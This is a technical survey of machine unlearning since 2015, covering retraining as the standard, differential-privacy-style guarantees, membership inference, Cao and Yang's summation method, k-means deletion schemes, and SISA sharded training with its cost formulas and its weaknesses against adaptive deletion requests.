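# Machine unlearning since 2015: its methods, its guarantees and the problem of verification

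## What it means to remove data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model with less computation than retraining it from scratch. The term dates from a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang.

The oldest reason to remove data from a trained model is privacy. Someone asks a company to erase their records, often under a legal right to erasure, after the company has already trained a model on them. A second reason is corrupted data: wrong labels, outdated records, or examples that an attacker planted to make the model misbehave. *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) counts all of these among the field's motives. More recently, developers have wanted to rid models of unwanted abilities, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The standard definitions of unlearning concern listed records, but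 a model can pick up an ability from examples that nobody has identified. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing abilities is a different problem and needs its own definition.

### How an example stays in the weights

An image classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights and corrects them a little at a time. At each step the training program shows the model a small batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is large when the answers fit the labels badly. For classifiers the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01. The program then shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

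θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(θ)

Here θ is the weights before the step and θ′ is the weights after it. The gradient ∇ℓ(θ) lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises, and the learning rate η is a small constant that sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, many thousands of times, often passing over the whole data set repeatedly.

Deleting the training data after a model has been trained does not change the model's weights. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) point out in *Descent-to-Delete* that deleting a record from a database may keep it out of future models but does nothing about existing ones. The record can still influence future models if their developers train them on an old model's outputs.

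One record among millions usually matters very little to a trained model, but some records matter a good deal. Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a cat that somebody has labelled "chair". A large network has enough weights to learn what cats look like in general and still answer "chair" for this one picture, because it has memorised the label. A new network trained without the picture will call it a cat.

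Researchers measure this with a memorisation score, which is a difference between two probabilities:

mem = Pr[a model trained with the example gives its label] − Pr[a model trained without it gives its label]

If 95 of 100 networks trained on the picture label it "chair", and 2 of 100 trained without it do so, the score is 0.93. For an ordinary, correctly labelled picture of a cat, the counts might be 99 and 97, giving a score of 0.02. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated such scores by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. The highest scores went to mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual pictures. Memorising them had some benefit, because an odd training picture can be the only one that resembles some odd test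 picture. Removing that 32% lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing an equally large random selection.

Neural networks can memorize training labels on a large scale. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that they could learn entirely random image labels perfectly, with no change to the training settings. The images contained no information about these labels, so the networks could only get them right by memorizing them.

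Language models memorise text in a similar sense, by giving a passage from their training data an unusually high probability. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered two whole novels nearly word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reproducing a short passage is weaker evidence of memorisation, since a capable model can sometimes guess how a sentence ends. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a model to continue Wikipedia passages by ten tokens (words or pieces of words). It reproduced passages from outside its training data about a quarter as often as passages from within it. They propose calling a passage memorised only when the model's probability for it exceeds a baseline set by similar text from outside the training data.

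Subtracting the updates that an example caused during training can fail to remove its influence, because later updates depend on earlier ones. Suppose a model has a single weight w and outputs w for every input. The loss for a target y is (w − y)²/2, so the gradient is w − y, and the learning rate is 0.5. Training starts at w = 0. An example with target 4 moves w to 2. The next example has target 2, which the model already meets, so w stays at 2. Subtracting the first example's update returns w to 0, but training on the second example alone would have moved w to 1.

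When a deep network is trained, each step depends on the earlier ones, and the order of the training data is random. Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot observe in *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* that to erase a training example's contribution, one would first have to calculate it, which is very hard for deep learning.

A memorised label also isn't confined to a single layer. Feldman and Zhang took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and kept everything but its final layer. They then trained thousands of new final layers on random parts of the data. Only 38 examples had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. Most of the memorisation had therefore happened before the final layer, so retraining that layer without an example would leave most of the example's influence in the network.

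### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set contains the training examples whose influence is to be removed, and the retain set contains all the others. The retrained model is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine-learning conference's 2023 competition on unlearning. The organisers imagined a company with a model trained on photographs of faces to guess people's ages. When some of those people ask for their data to be deleted, their photographs are the forget set, everyone else's are the retain set, and the retrained model is the one the company would have had if those people had never taken part.

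Retraining certainly removes the data, but training a modern deep model can take several weeks and cost millions of dollars, according to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022), and removal requests may keep arriving. Researchers therefore look for faster and cheaper procedures, which they judge by comparison with the retrained model.

Retraining can produce many different models, however, because training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing the seed, the number that determines those random choices, produces a different network. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image set, varying only the random starting weights. Accuracy was around 90%, with a standard deviation of only 0.23 percentage points,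 but two such networks predicted different classes for about 10.7% of the test images on average.

They then held all randomness fixed and changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, one network was at 41% accuracy and the other at 31%. Both finished near 90%, and repeated runs with such tiny changes varied about as much as runs with entirely different starting weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) confirm in *The Butterfly Effect* that changing a single weight early in training sends otherwise identical runs to different solutions, though this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, also changes the list of weights without changing the function.

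Comparing models weight by weight is close to useless for deep networks, because an unlearned model may be far from one retrained model and still be no farther from it than a second retrained model would be. It makes more sense to compare distributions of models. Retraining many times without the deleted data, using different random seeds, produces one distribution. Repeatedly training on all the data and then unlearning produces another. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the two distributions match.

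Under this standard, a model can still be right about the forget set after unlearning, because a retrained model can be too. A model retrained without one ordinary, correctly labelled cat photograph out of thousands will almost certainly recognise the cat, because it has learned about cats from the others. Unlearning has to remove only the additional knowledge that came from training on that photograph. If the model barely memorised an example, and the example had little effect on its other answers, unlearning it should leave the model almost unchanged. Removing the mislabelled cat, however, should make the answer "chair" disappear.

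So a procedure that makes the model fail on every forgotten photograph has gone further than removal requires. An observer could also tell from the failures which photographs someone had asked to remove.

### Putting a number on the difference

To state how nearly the two clouds coincide, researchers borrow a measure from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about any one person in the data. Neel and colleagues credit Ginart and colleagues, in 2019, with first applying it to deletion. Write U for the model that comes out of unlearning and A for the retrained model, both random because of their seeds. Let R be any set of possible outcomes, for instance "all networks that label this picture a chair". The two are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every such R,

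Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A ∈ R] + δ

Pr[A ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ

If ε = 1 and δ = 0, no outcome is more than e (about 2.72) times as likely under one procedure as under the other. If 10% of retrained networks classify the cat as a chair, at most about 27% of unlearned networks may do so. The bound also limits overshooting. If 3% of retrained networks get an ordinary forgotten photograph wrong, at most about 8% of unlearned networks may. A small δ allows rare outcomes to exceed this ratio, including outcomes possible under only one procedure.

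An equivalent reading may be easier to judge. Hand somebody one model and ask whether it came from unlearning or from retraining. The 2024 competition report by Triantafillou and colleagues gives the limit on any such test, however clever and however much computing power it uses:

false positive rate + e^ε · false negative rate ≥ 1 − δ

The same holds with the two rates exchanged. If δ = 0 and a test errs equally often in both directions, it can guess correctly at most 73% of the time at ε = 1. The limit is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, barely better than chance, and 99.3% at ε = 5, where the guarantee has little practical meaning.

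Definitions differ in whether they compare the full set of weights or only the model's answers. A bound on the weights is stronger because it also applies to anything computed from them. Some definitions also relax the standard of comparison. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses one that allows comparison with the output of some other reference procedure, provided that the procedure used only the retain set. This still guarantees closeness to a model produced without the forgotten data, but not necessarily to the model that ordinary retraining would have produced.

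### Guessing who was in the training data

A membership inference attack is a statistical test that uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a given example was in its training data. The simplest version guesses that an example is a "member" of the training data if the model's loss on it is low, because training lowers the loss on the examples it uses. But easy images have a low loss whether or not the model was trained on them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, found that this attack was right 60% of the time on a CIFAR-10 network, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. Their own attack estimates what loss to expect for each example. The attacker trains many similar networks, half with the example and half without, and compares the target model's loss on the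 example with the losses of each group. When both attacks were set to wrongly flag only one non-member in a thousand, theirs identified 8.4% of members and the simple loss test identified almost none.

Carlini and colleagues also warn against judging attacks by their average accuracy. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest is right 50.05% of the time. An attack with a 50.05% chance of being right about each person has the same average accuracy, but it does no real harm because it can't identify anyone with confidence, while the first attack does.

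Language models are harder targets for membership inference attacks. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion weights to test a strong version of the attack. Under typical training conditions, it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If an attack can still pick out the forget set after unlearning, but could not do so from a model retrained without that data, some of the data's influence remains. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the influence is gone, because the attack may have been poor.

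### Exact, certified and heuristic unlearning

Exact unlearning produces a model with the same probability distribution as one retrained without the forget set, which is the case ε = δ = 0. All other unlearning is approximate, meaning that its output is only intended to be close to that distribution. Approximate unlearning is certified if there is a proof that bounds how well anyone could distinguish the result from the retrained model. Without such a proof it is called heuristic, and how well it worked can only be judged by testing.

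Researchers disagree about the value of exact unlearning. Choquette-Choo and colleagues prefer it, partly because non-experts find a probabilistic guarantee hard to grasp and partly because such a guarantee may not satisfy every regulator. Sarmasarkar and colleagues consider exact unlearning largely impractical at scale, since existing schemes either work only for simple models or sacrifice some of the model's quality to reduce the computation needed for deletion.

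## Cao and Yang's method of 2015

In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, Cao and Yang (2015) aimed to remove data from whole systems, not just from models. Companies copy and process the data they collect, so one person's film rating ends up in backups, in a table of similar films, and in the recommendations computed from that table. Cao and Yang call this trail of copies and derived results the data's lineage. A "forgetting system" would remove a record and its whole lineage quickly and on request. One member of their laboratory had lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the television show *Jeopardy!*. The owner deleted the search from his history, but his phone went on showing him news about the show because Google's software had kept what it had inferred from the search.

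Trained models are among the hardest parts of the lineage to clean up, and Cao and Yang called this task machine unlearning. They judged it by two measures, completeness and timeliness. Completeness is the share of test inputs on which the unlearned model and a retrained model give the same prediction. The prediction need not be correct, so the models agree even if both classify the same spam message as harmless. Timeliness is how many times faster unlearning is than retraining.

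Before 2015, researchers could already remove examples from certain kinds of model. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) lists fast deletion methods for linear models, citing textbooks from the 1980s, and for nearest-neighbour methods, which look up similar stored examples. In 2001 Cauwenberghs and Poggio published a way to add or remove single examples in a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Each of these methods suited one family of algorithms, while Cao and Yang's applied to many, including two that had no incremental version before. Their method also covered feature selection, the stage before training at which a program picks the properties of the data that the model will use, because a deleted record can influence that choice too.

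### Subtracting from sums

In the single-weight example of the previous section, subtracting an example's update failed because a later update had already depended on it. Cao and Yang subtract at an earlier point in the calculation. The simplest form of their method applies to training programs that use the examples only through a small, fixed number of sums:

G_k = Σ g_k(x_i, l_i), for k = 1, …, m

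model = Learn(G_1, G_2, …, G_m)

Here x_i is the i-th training example and l_i is its label. Each g_k is a function that turns one example into a number or a list of numbers. The company stores the sums alongside the model. To forget example p, it computes that example's term in every sum, subtracts it, and runs Learn again on the results:

G_k′ = G_k − g_k(x_p, l_p)

The new sums equal those that retraining would compute from the retain set. Learn takes only these sums as input, so it produces the same model as retraining, and unlearning is exact. Unlearning takes m subtractions and one run of Learn, and neither grows with the size of the training set. The company still needs the example one last time to compute what to subtract.

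Fitting a line y = θx by least squares, for instance, uses two sums, A = Σx² and b = Σxy, and the slope is θ = b/A. For the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 3), A is 14, b is 19 and the slope is about 1.36. Forgetting the third point means subtracting 9 from each sum, which leaves A = 5 and b = 10. The new slope is 2, and the line passes through both remaining points.

A naive Bayes classifier can be trained using only counts, which are sums of ones and zeros. Suppose a company trains one on ten emails, four of them spam, and then has to remove the influence of a spam email that contains "prize" but not "meeting".

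| Count | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All emails | 10 | 9 |
| Spam emails | 4 | 3 |
| Emails with "prize" | 4 | 3 |
| Spam emails with "prize" | 3 | 2 |
| Spam emails with "meeting" | 1 | 1 |

Before the removal, the classifier gives an email with the word "prize" this probability of being spam:

P(spam) · P("prize" | spam) / P("prize") = (4/10 · 3/4) / (4/10) = 0.75

After the removal, the same formula gives

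(3/9 · 2/3) / (3/9) ≈ 0.67

This is correct, since two of the three remaining emails with "prize" are spam. The share of spam emails that contain "meeting" also changes, from 1/4 to 1/3. The deleted email did not contain that word, but its removal leaves three spam emails instead of four.

Cao and Yang's account of this case has a misprint. They give the updated share of a label L as (N_L − 1)/N, where N_L is the number of examples with that label and N is the total number of examples. The total has also fallen by one, so the denominator should be N − 1. With the misprint, P(spam) would be 3/10 instead of 3/9, and the classifier would give the email a probability of 0.6.

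Learning from sums is older than unlearning. Kearns, in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998), studied how to learn from data with wrong labels. His algorithms can't examine individual examples and can only request estimates of statistics, such as how often an email is spam and contains "prize". Chu, Kim and colleagues, in *Map-Reduce for Machine Learning on Multicore* (2006), used the same model to speed up training. They rewrote ten common algorithms as sums, so that several processors could each add up a part in parallel. Cao and Yang took this form from them and saw that, because the terms are added separately, a company can subtract one later. Their sums are exact totals over the training set, whereas Kearns's algorithms used estimates.

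Some learning problems do not fit the form. One is learning a parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of certain hidden bits are 1. According to *Noise Tolerant Learning* (2003), an algorithm can learn these functions efficiently from clean examples but provably not from statistical queries, because averages over many random examples give almost no information about which bits matter. Parity learning is a rather artificial problem, and Cao and Yang thought that very few practical algorithms fell outside their form. That was true only if the form included algorithms whose sums change during training, for which a single subtraction is not enough.

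### When later sums depend on earlier ones

K-means clustering sorts points into k groups. It starts from k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Each average is a sum divided by a count, but which points go into the sum depends on the centres' positions after the previous round. Cao and Yang call algorithms with this kind of dependence adaptive.

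Gradient descent is adaptive too, and Ullah and Arora (2023), in *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning*, show exactly where subtraction stops working for it. Suppose every step uses the average gradient over all n examples. The first step starts from the same weights with or without the forgotten example, so its corrected gradient is cheap to compute:

(n · old average gradient − forgotten example's gradient) / (n − 1)

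This correction slightly changes the weights after the first step. The old gradient for the second step was computed at the old weights, so the program has to recompute the gradient of every remaining example at the new ones. The same is true of every later step, so the procedure amounts to retraining.

Cao and Yang therefore start from the finished solution instead of replaying the training. They subtract the forgotten example from the sums of the last round and resume training on the retain set. One example among many usually shifts the solution only a little, so they expected a few more rounds to be enough.

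Whether unlearning this way is complete depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms, such as support vector machines, converge to the same solution from any starting point, so resuming training gives the same result as retraining. In practice a program stops when it is close enough, so the two results may differ very slightly. Other algorithms, such as k-means, can converge to several solutions. For these, Cao and Yang argue that unlearning is complete if a fresh training run could have started from the adjusted solution, because that run would have gone through the same steps as the resumed one. They concede that the method may be incomplete if no fresh run could start there, if training does not converge, or if it converges to a solution that retraining could never reach, but they expect these cases to be rare.

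### Four working systems

Cao and Yang tested unlearning on four systems that others had designed. They attacked each system first to see whether unlearning would undo the damage. The table gives the time taken to remove a single example.

| System | Retraining | Unlearning | Speed-up | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LensKit (recommends films) | 4 min 56 s | 45 s | 6.57 | 100% |
| Zozzle (detects malicious JavaScript) | 26 hours | 0.99 s | about 95,000 | 100% |
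| Spam filter for social networks | 30 min | 0.02 s | about 84,000 | 99.4% |
| PJScan (detects malicious PDF files) | 0.157 s | 0.156 s | 1 | 100% |

LensKit recommends films by computing how similar every two films are in their users' ratings. Removing one rating changes the user's average, which affects how the program counts all of that user's other ratings. The program must then update the similarity of every pair of films. This takes a lot of computation, so the speedup over retraining was small even with 10 million ratings. In ten trials, the recommendations after unlearning were identical to those after retraining, and the similarities differed by less than a millionth because of rounding. In the attack on LensKit, the attacker tried to infer a user's new rating from changes in the table of similarities. After unlearning, the attacker could learn nothing about the deleted rating.

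Zozzle is a naive Bayes classifier like the one above, with a feature selection stage that also uses only counts. The original program was not public, so Cao and Yang used an independent copy and trained it on more than 100,000 malicious scripts. They then added scripts with made-up features, equal in number to 10% of the training set, and the share of malicious scripts that Zozzle caught fell from 93.1% to 37.8%. Unlearning the added scripts restored it to 93.1%. The speed-up in the table is for unlearning one script, and the time needed rises in proportion to the number removed. Unlearning the more than 13,000 scripts in the attack, at a second each, would take over three and a half hours, which is perhaps seven times faster than retraining. According to Cao and Yang, retraining is faster when more than 63% of the training set has to be removed.

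The spam filter uses a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, which did not fit the summation form. Cao and Yang instead continued training with a second tree-building program, giving it the polluted examples again with the opposite labels. Polluting 1.75% of the training data had cut the share of spam caught from 99.1% to 17.6%, and the further training brought it back to 98.5%. This repaired the filter well, but it is hard to call it removal, because both the polluted examples and their relabelled copies influenced the final tree. The 99.4% in the table is the share of test messages that the repaired filter classified the same way as the filter from before the attack.

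Cao and Yang tried resuming an adaptive algorithm on only one of the four systems, PJScan. Its dataset had just 65 files, half of them for training, and starting and stopping the program took up nearly all the running time. Rounds of training are a fairer measure, and retraining took 42 rounds while unlearning took 2.4 on average. But PJScan is a kind of support vector machine, so it belongs to the easy case with one solution. Cao and Yang did not test resumed training on an algorithm with many solutions, and none of the four systems was a neural network.

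### Random training and neural networks

Cao and Yang allowed for randomness in training by calling unlearning complete if the result is "consistent with one of the retrained systems". This standard is loose because it doesn't account for how likely retraining is to produce each system.

A small k-means example shows the gap. Four points lie at the corners of a rectangle, (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 2), and a fifth lies at (1.5, 3), just above the top edge. The program looks for two clusters, starting with two randomly chosen points as centres. Of the ten possible starts, four end with the upper points in one cluster and the lower points in the other, and six end with a division into left and right. When the program forgets the fifth point and resumes, the centres move a little but no corner changes cluster, so the result is still an upper-lower division 40% of the time. Retraining on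 the four corners alone gives that division for two of the six possible starts, or 33%. Retraining could have produced each unlearned model, so each counts as complete, but the forgotten point still affects how likely each division is.

The difference can be much larger. In the previous section's example of a cat photograph labelled "chair", 2 of 100 networks trained without the photograph still classified it as a chair. A procedure that always returned one of those two networks would satisfy Cao and Yang's standard, but it would make this error fifty times as common as retraining does. With δ = 0, that means an ε of at least 3.9.

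Ginart and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had defined deletion for randomised algorithms. They proposed the standard now called exact unlearning, which requires the distribution of models after deletion to be identical to the distribution after retraining without the deleted data, and applied it to a new version of k-means. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues set the same requirement in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), noting that different data sets can lead to the same weights.

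Measuring completeness as a percentage has a related problem for neural networks, because even networks trained on the same data make different predictions. Two of Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, trained this way, would score only about 89% against each other, and an unlearned network could hardly score higher.

Neural networks fit the adaptive form in theory, since Chu and colleagues had already written the networks' gradients as sums. But training them takes thousands of steps, each dependent on the one before, and according to *Learn to Forget* (2020), a slight change at one step can make the model considerably worse. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that the error of Cao and Yang's method has no bound unless training takes only a few steps.

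Resuming from the finished network doesn't solve this. Cao and Yang's condition for algorithms with several solutions fails, because a fresh run starts from random weights, which in practice are never those of a trained network. Memorised examples pose a more basic difficulty. A large network can fit its whole training set almost perfectly, including the cat labelled "chair". After that picture is removed, the loss on the remaining examples is still close to zero, and so are their gradients. Resumed training then hardly changes the weights, and the network may still label the picture "chair". Cao and Yang expected resuming to be fast because the old solution is nearly right for the remaining data, but for the same reason it may not remove what the network has memorised.

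Cao and Yang's approach attracted early funding of $1.2 million over four years from the US National Science Foundation, according to Lehigh Engineering's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*. They planned to develop statistical tests of whether unlearning had removed the unwanted data. Later researchers kept the name and the problem more than the technique. Ginart and colleagues cite it as one of several fast updates for linear models. In 2025 the paper won a Test of Time Award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where it had first appeared. Columbia Computer Science's *Four Professors Recognized with Test of Time Awards* (2025) reports that it won for introducing the concept of machine unlearning.

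## Exact unlearning by retraining part of a model

Resuming training from a finished solution can leave traces of a deleted example, as the five-point k-means example showed. Retraining leaves none, and it can take little computation if the company arranged the original training so that each example affects only a small part of it. Ginart and colleagues showed how to do this for k-means in 2019. One of them had received an email from the UK Biobank, a medical and genetic database of half a million people, saying that some participants no longer wanted researchers to use their data.

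### Two versions of k-means

Ginart and colleagues consider a company that trains a model on n examples and then receives m deletion requests, one at a time. After each request, the company must produce a model that meets the standard of exact unlearning. They measure the average computing time per request, which is the total time, including the original training, divided by m. Training has to read every example at least once, so this average can't fall below the order of n/m. They call an algorithm that reaches this order deletion efficient. With 100,000 examples and 1,000 requests, the minimum is about 100 examples' worth of work per request, whereas full retraining reads nearly 100,000 examples each time.

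Quantised k-means rounds each new centre to the nearest point of a randomly shifted grid and saves the state of every iteration. Suppose all coordinates lie between 0 and 1 and a cluster has 10,000 points. Removing one point moves the cluster's average by at most about 0.0001 in each coordinate. If the grid lines are 0.01 apart, each rounded coordinate changes at most about 1% of the time.

When a deletion request arrives, the program checks whether any rounded centre, in any round, would have been different without the point. If not, the same training run without the point would have ended with the same centres, so the program keeps them and only updates its records. If a centre would have changed, or if the point was one of the random starting centres, the program retrains from scratch. Retraining takes longer on a larger data set but is needed proportionately less often, so for a fixed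 grid and number of requests, the expected deletion time doesn't grow with the size of the data set.

The divide-and-conquer version splits the points at random into groups, runs k-means on each group, and then runs k-means again on the resulting centres. Deleting a point requires rerunning k-means only on that point's group and then on the centres. With a million points in 1,000 groups and ten centres per group, that means about 1,000 points and then 10,000 centres, instead of a million points.

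Ginart and colleagues tested both versions on six data sets, with 1,000 random deletions each. On a million records of network traffic, the quantised version was 584 times faster than repeated retraining. It was only 2.2 times faster on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 coordinates per image, because the rounding is more likely to change when there are more coordinates. The divide-and-conquer version was 13 to 71 times faster. On four of the six data sets, each version's clusters fitted the data less than 4% worse than those of ordinary k-means. The worst fit was 44% worse, for the divide-and-conquer version on the smallest set.

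### SISA training

Ginart and colleagues recommended modularity, meaning that each part of a model should depend on only part of the data, as a general principle for designing such systems. Bourtoule and colleagues applied it to neural networks with a method they call SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It has four steps:

1. Divide the training set at random into S shards, so that each example is in exactly one.
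2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of gradients between them.
3. Divide each shard into R slices. Train its model on slice 1 and save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights. Continue on slices 1 and 2 together, save another, and go on until the model has trained on the whole shard.
4. To classify a new input, let all S models vote and return the most common answer.

To forget an example, the company finds the example's shard and slice, loads the last checkpoint from before that slice, and repeats the rest of that model's training without the example. The other models were not trained on the example, so they need no changes. If the company follows this procedure, the result has the same distribution as a SISA ensemble trained from scratch on the retain set. The guarantee does not cover how such an ensemble compares with one network trained on all the data.

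If the cat photograph labelled "chair" is in one of 20 shards, the model trained on that shard may have memorised the label, while the other 19 will probably classify the picture as a cat. The ensemble would then output "cat" even before any deletion. The photograph still influences that one model's weights, though, and the model's vote could decide a close result on another picture.

The voting step must not learn from the training data, or it would need unlearning too. Bourtoule and colleagues tried training an extra model to weight the votes, but the gain in accuracy was too small to justify retraining it after deletions.

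### What a deletion costs

With the data split into S equal shards, a single deletion request requires retraining on one shard, or 1/S of the data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues illustrate this with a million data points in ten shards, where deleting one point means retraining on 99,999 points instead of 999,999.

Several requests handled together may fall in the same shard or in different ones. If they are random, any one request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and all K requests miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The average number of shards to retrain is therefore

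S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

With 20 shards, a single request requires retraining on 5% of the data, a batch of 20 on about 64%, and a batch of 100 on more than 99%. A batch of 60, three times the number of shards (K = 3S), requires retraining on 95%, which fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the savings disappear at about that point. A company that handles requests one by one retrains only one shard each time, but after 20 requests it has done about as much work as one full retraining.

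Slicing saves less. Stage i of a shard's training uses i slices, so with equal numbers of passes the whole training takes 1 + 2 + … + R = R(R + 1)/2 units of work. If the forgotten example is in slice r, the first r − 1 stages remain valid, which saves r(r − 1)/2 units. Averaged over all slices, the saving is (R² − 1)/6 units. The share of the work that remains is

1 − [(R² − 1)/6] / [R(R + 1)/2] = 2/3 + 1/(3R)

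Deleting one example requires repeating, on average, 73% of a shard's training with five slices and 67% with fifty. Slicing can't save more than a third on average, because the later stages are the largest and most deletions require repeating them. If several requests fall in one shard, retraining has to start from the earliest affected slice, so the saving is smaller.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each, which requires storing 1,000 checkpoints. They measured retraining in examples instead of hours, after checking that training time is proportional to the number of examples. The table compares their results with the speed-up that the formula predicts for sharding without slicing.

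| Data set | Requests | Predicted from shards alone | Reported speed-up | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records, 2 classes) | 8 | 3.0 | 4.63 | under 2 |
| SVHN (house numbers, 10 classes) | 18 | 1.7 | 2.45 | under 2 |
| Mini-ImageNet (photographs, 100 classes) | 4 | 5.4 | 8.01 | 16.7 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.2 | 1.36 | 19.45 |

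Under the formula, most of the difference between these speed-ups comes from the number of requests, though Bourtoule and colleagues present the larger ones as results for simple tasks and 1.36 as the result for a complex one. The largest speed-up in the table is for a complex task with only four requests. The difficulty of the task mainly affects accuracy. With 20 shards, each ImageNet model is trained on only about 64 of the roughly 1,280 pictures per class, whereas each Purchase model is trained on over 6,000 records per class. Ullah and Arora note that SISA has no theoretical guarantee of accuracy, even in simple settings.

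Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy in two ways. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes cut the average loss on ImageNet from about 16 to 12 points, where a prediction was correct if the right label was among the top five guesses. They also started every shard's model from the same network, already trained on ImageNet, before training it on CIFAR-100. With ten shards, this brought the loss to about 4 points for the top guess and under 1 point for the top five. SISA could not remove the influence of the ImageNet pictures used to train that shared network.

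They argue that requests would be rare enough, citing Google's experience with requests to remove search results, which suggests a rate of about one in a million. But the savings depend on the number of requests, not on their share of the data. At that rate, a training set of a billion examples would get 1,000 requests, and handling them together would mean retraining all 20 shards.

A company that knows who is likely to request deletion can put those people's data in a few small shards. In a simulation with three countries that had different request rates, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that people disadvantaged by a model may be more likely to request deletion, so grouping their data could make its predictions less fair.

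### Requests that depend on the published model

SISA's proof assumes that deletion requests are independent of the random division into shards. But people may ask for deletion because of what a published model does. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives the example of security researchers who demonstrate a privacy attack on a minority group, whose members then ask for their data to be removed. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) contrasts a person who can react after seeing how the model behaves with one who has to decide beforehand and then finds his personal information in the final model's output. Users benefit from being able to react, so a company can't simply rule such requests out.

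Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) use a small example in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* to show how these requests, which they call adaptive, break the guarantee. Every training example occurs twice, and the program divides the data at random into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the right label for examples it has seen and a blank for all others. If the two copies are in different shards, which happens two-thirds of the time, two models vote for the right label and the ensemble is correct. If both copies are in the same shard, the ensemble returns a blank by two votes to one.

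Now somebody requests the deletion of every example that the ensemble gets right. Only pairs that share a shard remain, so the ensemble gets every remaining example wrong. Full retraining would divide the remaining data into shards again and get about two-thirds of the examples right. The two outcomes are easy to tell apart, even though SISA followed its procedure and no remaining model was trained on a deleted example. The deleted data still influences the ensemble because it helped determine which examples stayed and how they were arranged in the shards.

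Gupta and colleagues found the same failure with neural networks on three image sets, in a setting where the company publishes every shard's model. Networks tend to have the highest confidence on examples they trained on, so the attacker guessed that each example belonged to the shard whose model gave its label the highest confidence. The attacker then deleted the examples guessed to be in half of the shards and checked whether those shards' models had become less accurate than the others. They would be less accurate half the time after full retraining, but after SISA's deletions the frequency differed detectably from one half.

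They fix this by using differential privacy to limit what the ensemble's answers reveal about the random division into shards, rather than about the data. The program draws each shard independently, so an example may be in several shards or in none, and adds noise to the vote. Someone who requests deletions after seeing the answers then knows little more about the shards than someone who chose their requests in advance. Each answer still reveals a little, so after a certain number of predictions the company has to retrain everything with new shards.

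The repaired guarantee is approximate. If the published answers are (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to the random choices, the bound on distinguishing unlearning from retraining loosens by a term of order ε²k + k√(δ/ε), where k is the number of shards. Gupta and colleagues concede that in most realistic settings the constants are too large for the theorem to be useful. But in their experiments, adding modest noise to the gradients defeated the attack with a small loss of accuracy. Methods without randomness, such as subtraction from fixed sums, don't have this problem.

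### Stable training and deletable forests

In *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021), Ullah and colleagues generalise the idea of retraining only when a deletion would have mattered. They measure a deletion's effect by the total variation distance, which is the largest change that removing an example makes to the probability of any set of trained models. If this distance is small, the existing model can usually take the place of a retrained one.

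In the five-point k-means example, resumed training gave the upper-lower division 40% of the time and retraining 33%. Suppose that when resumed training gives the upper-lower division, the company keeps it five times out of six and otherwise switches to the left-right one. The upper-lower division then occurs 40% × 5/6 ≈ 33% of the time, exactly as after retraining, and the company has to switch in fewer than 7% of all runs.

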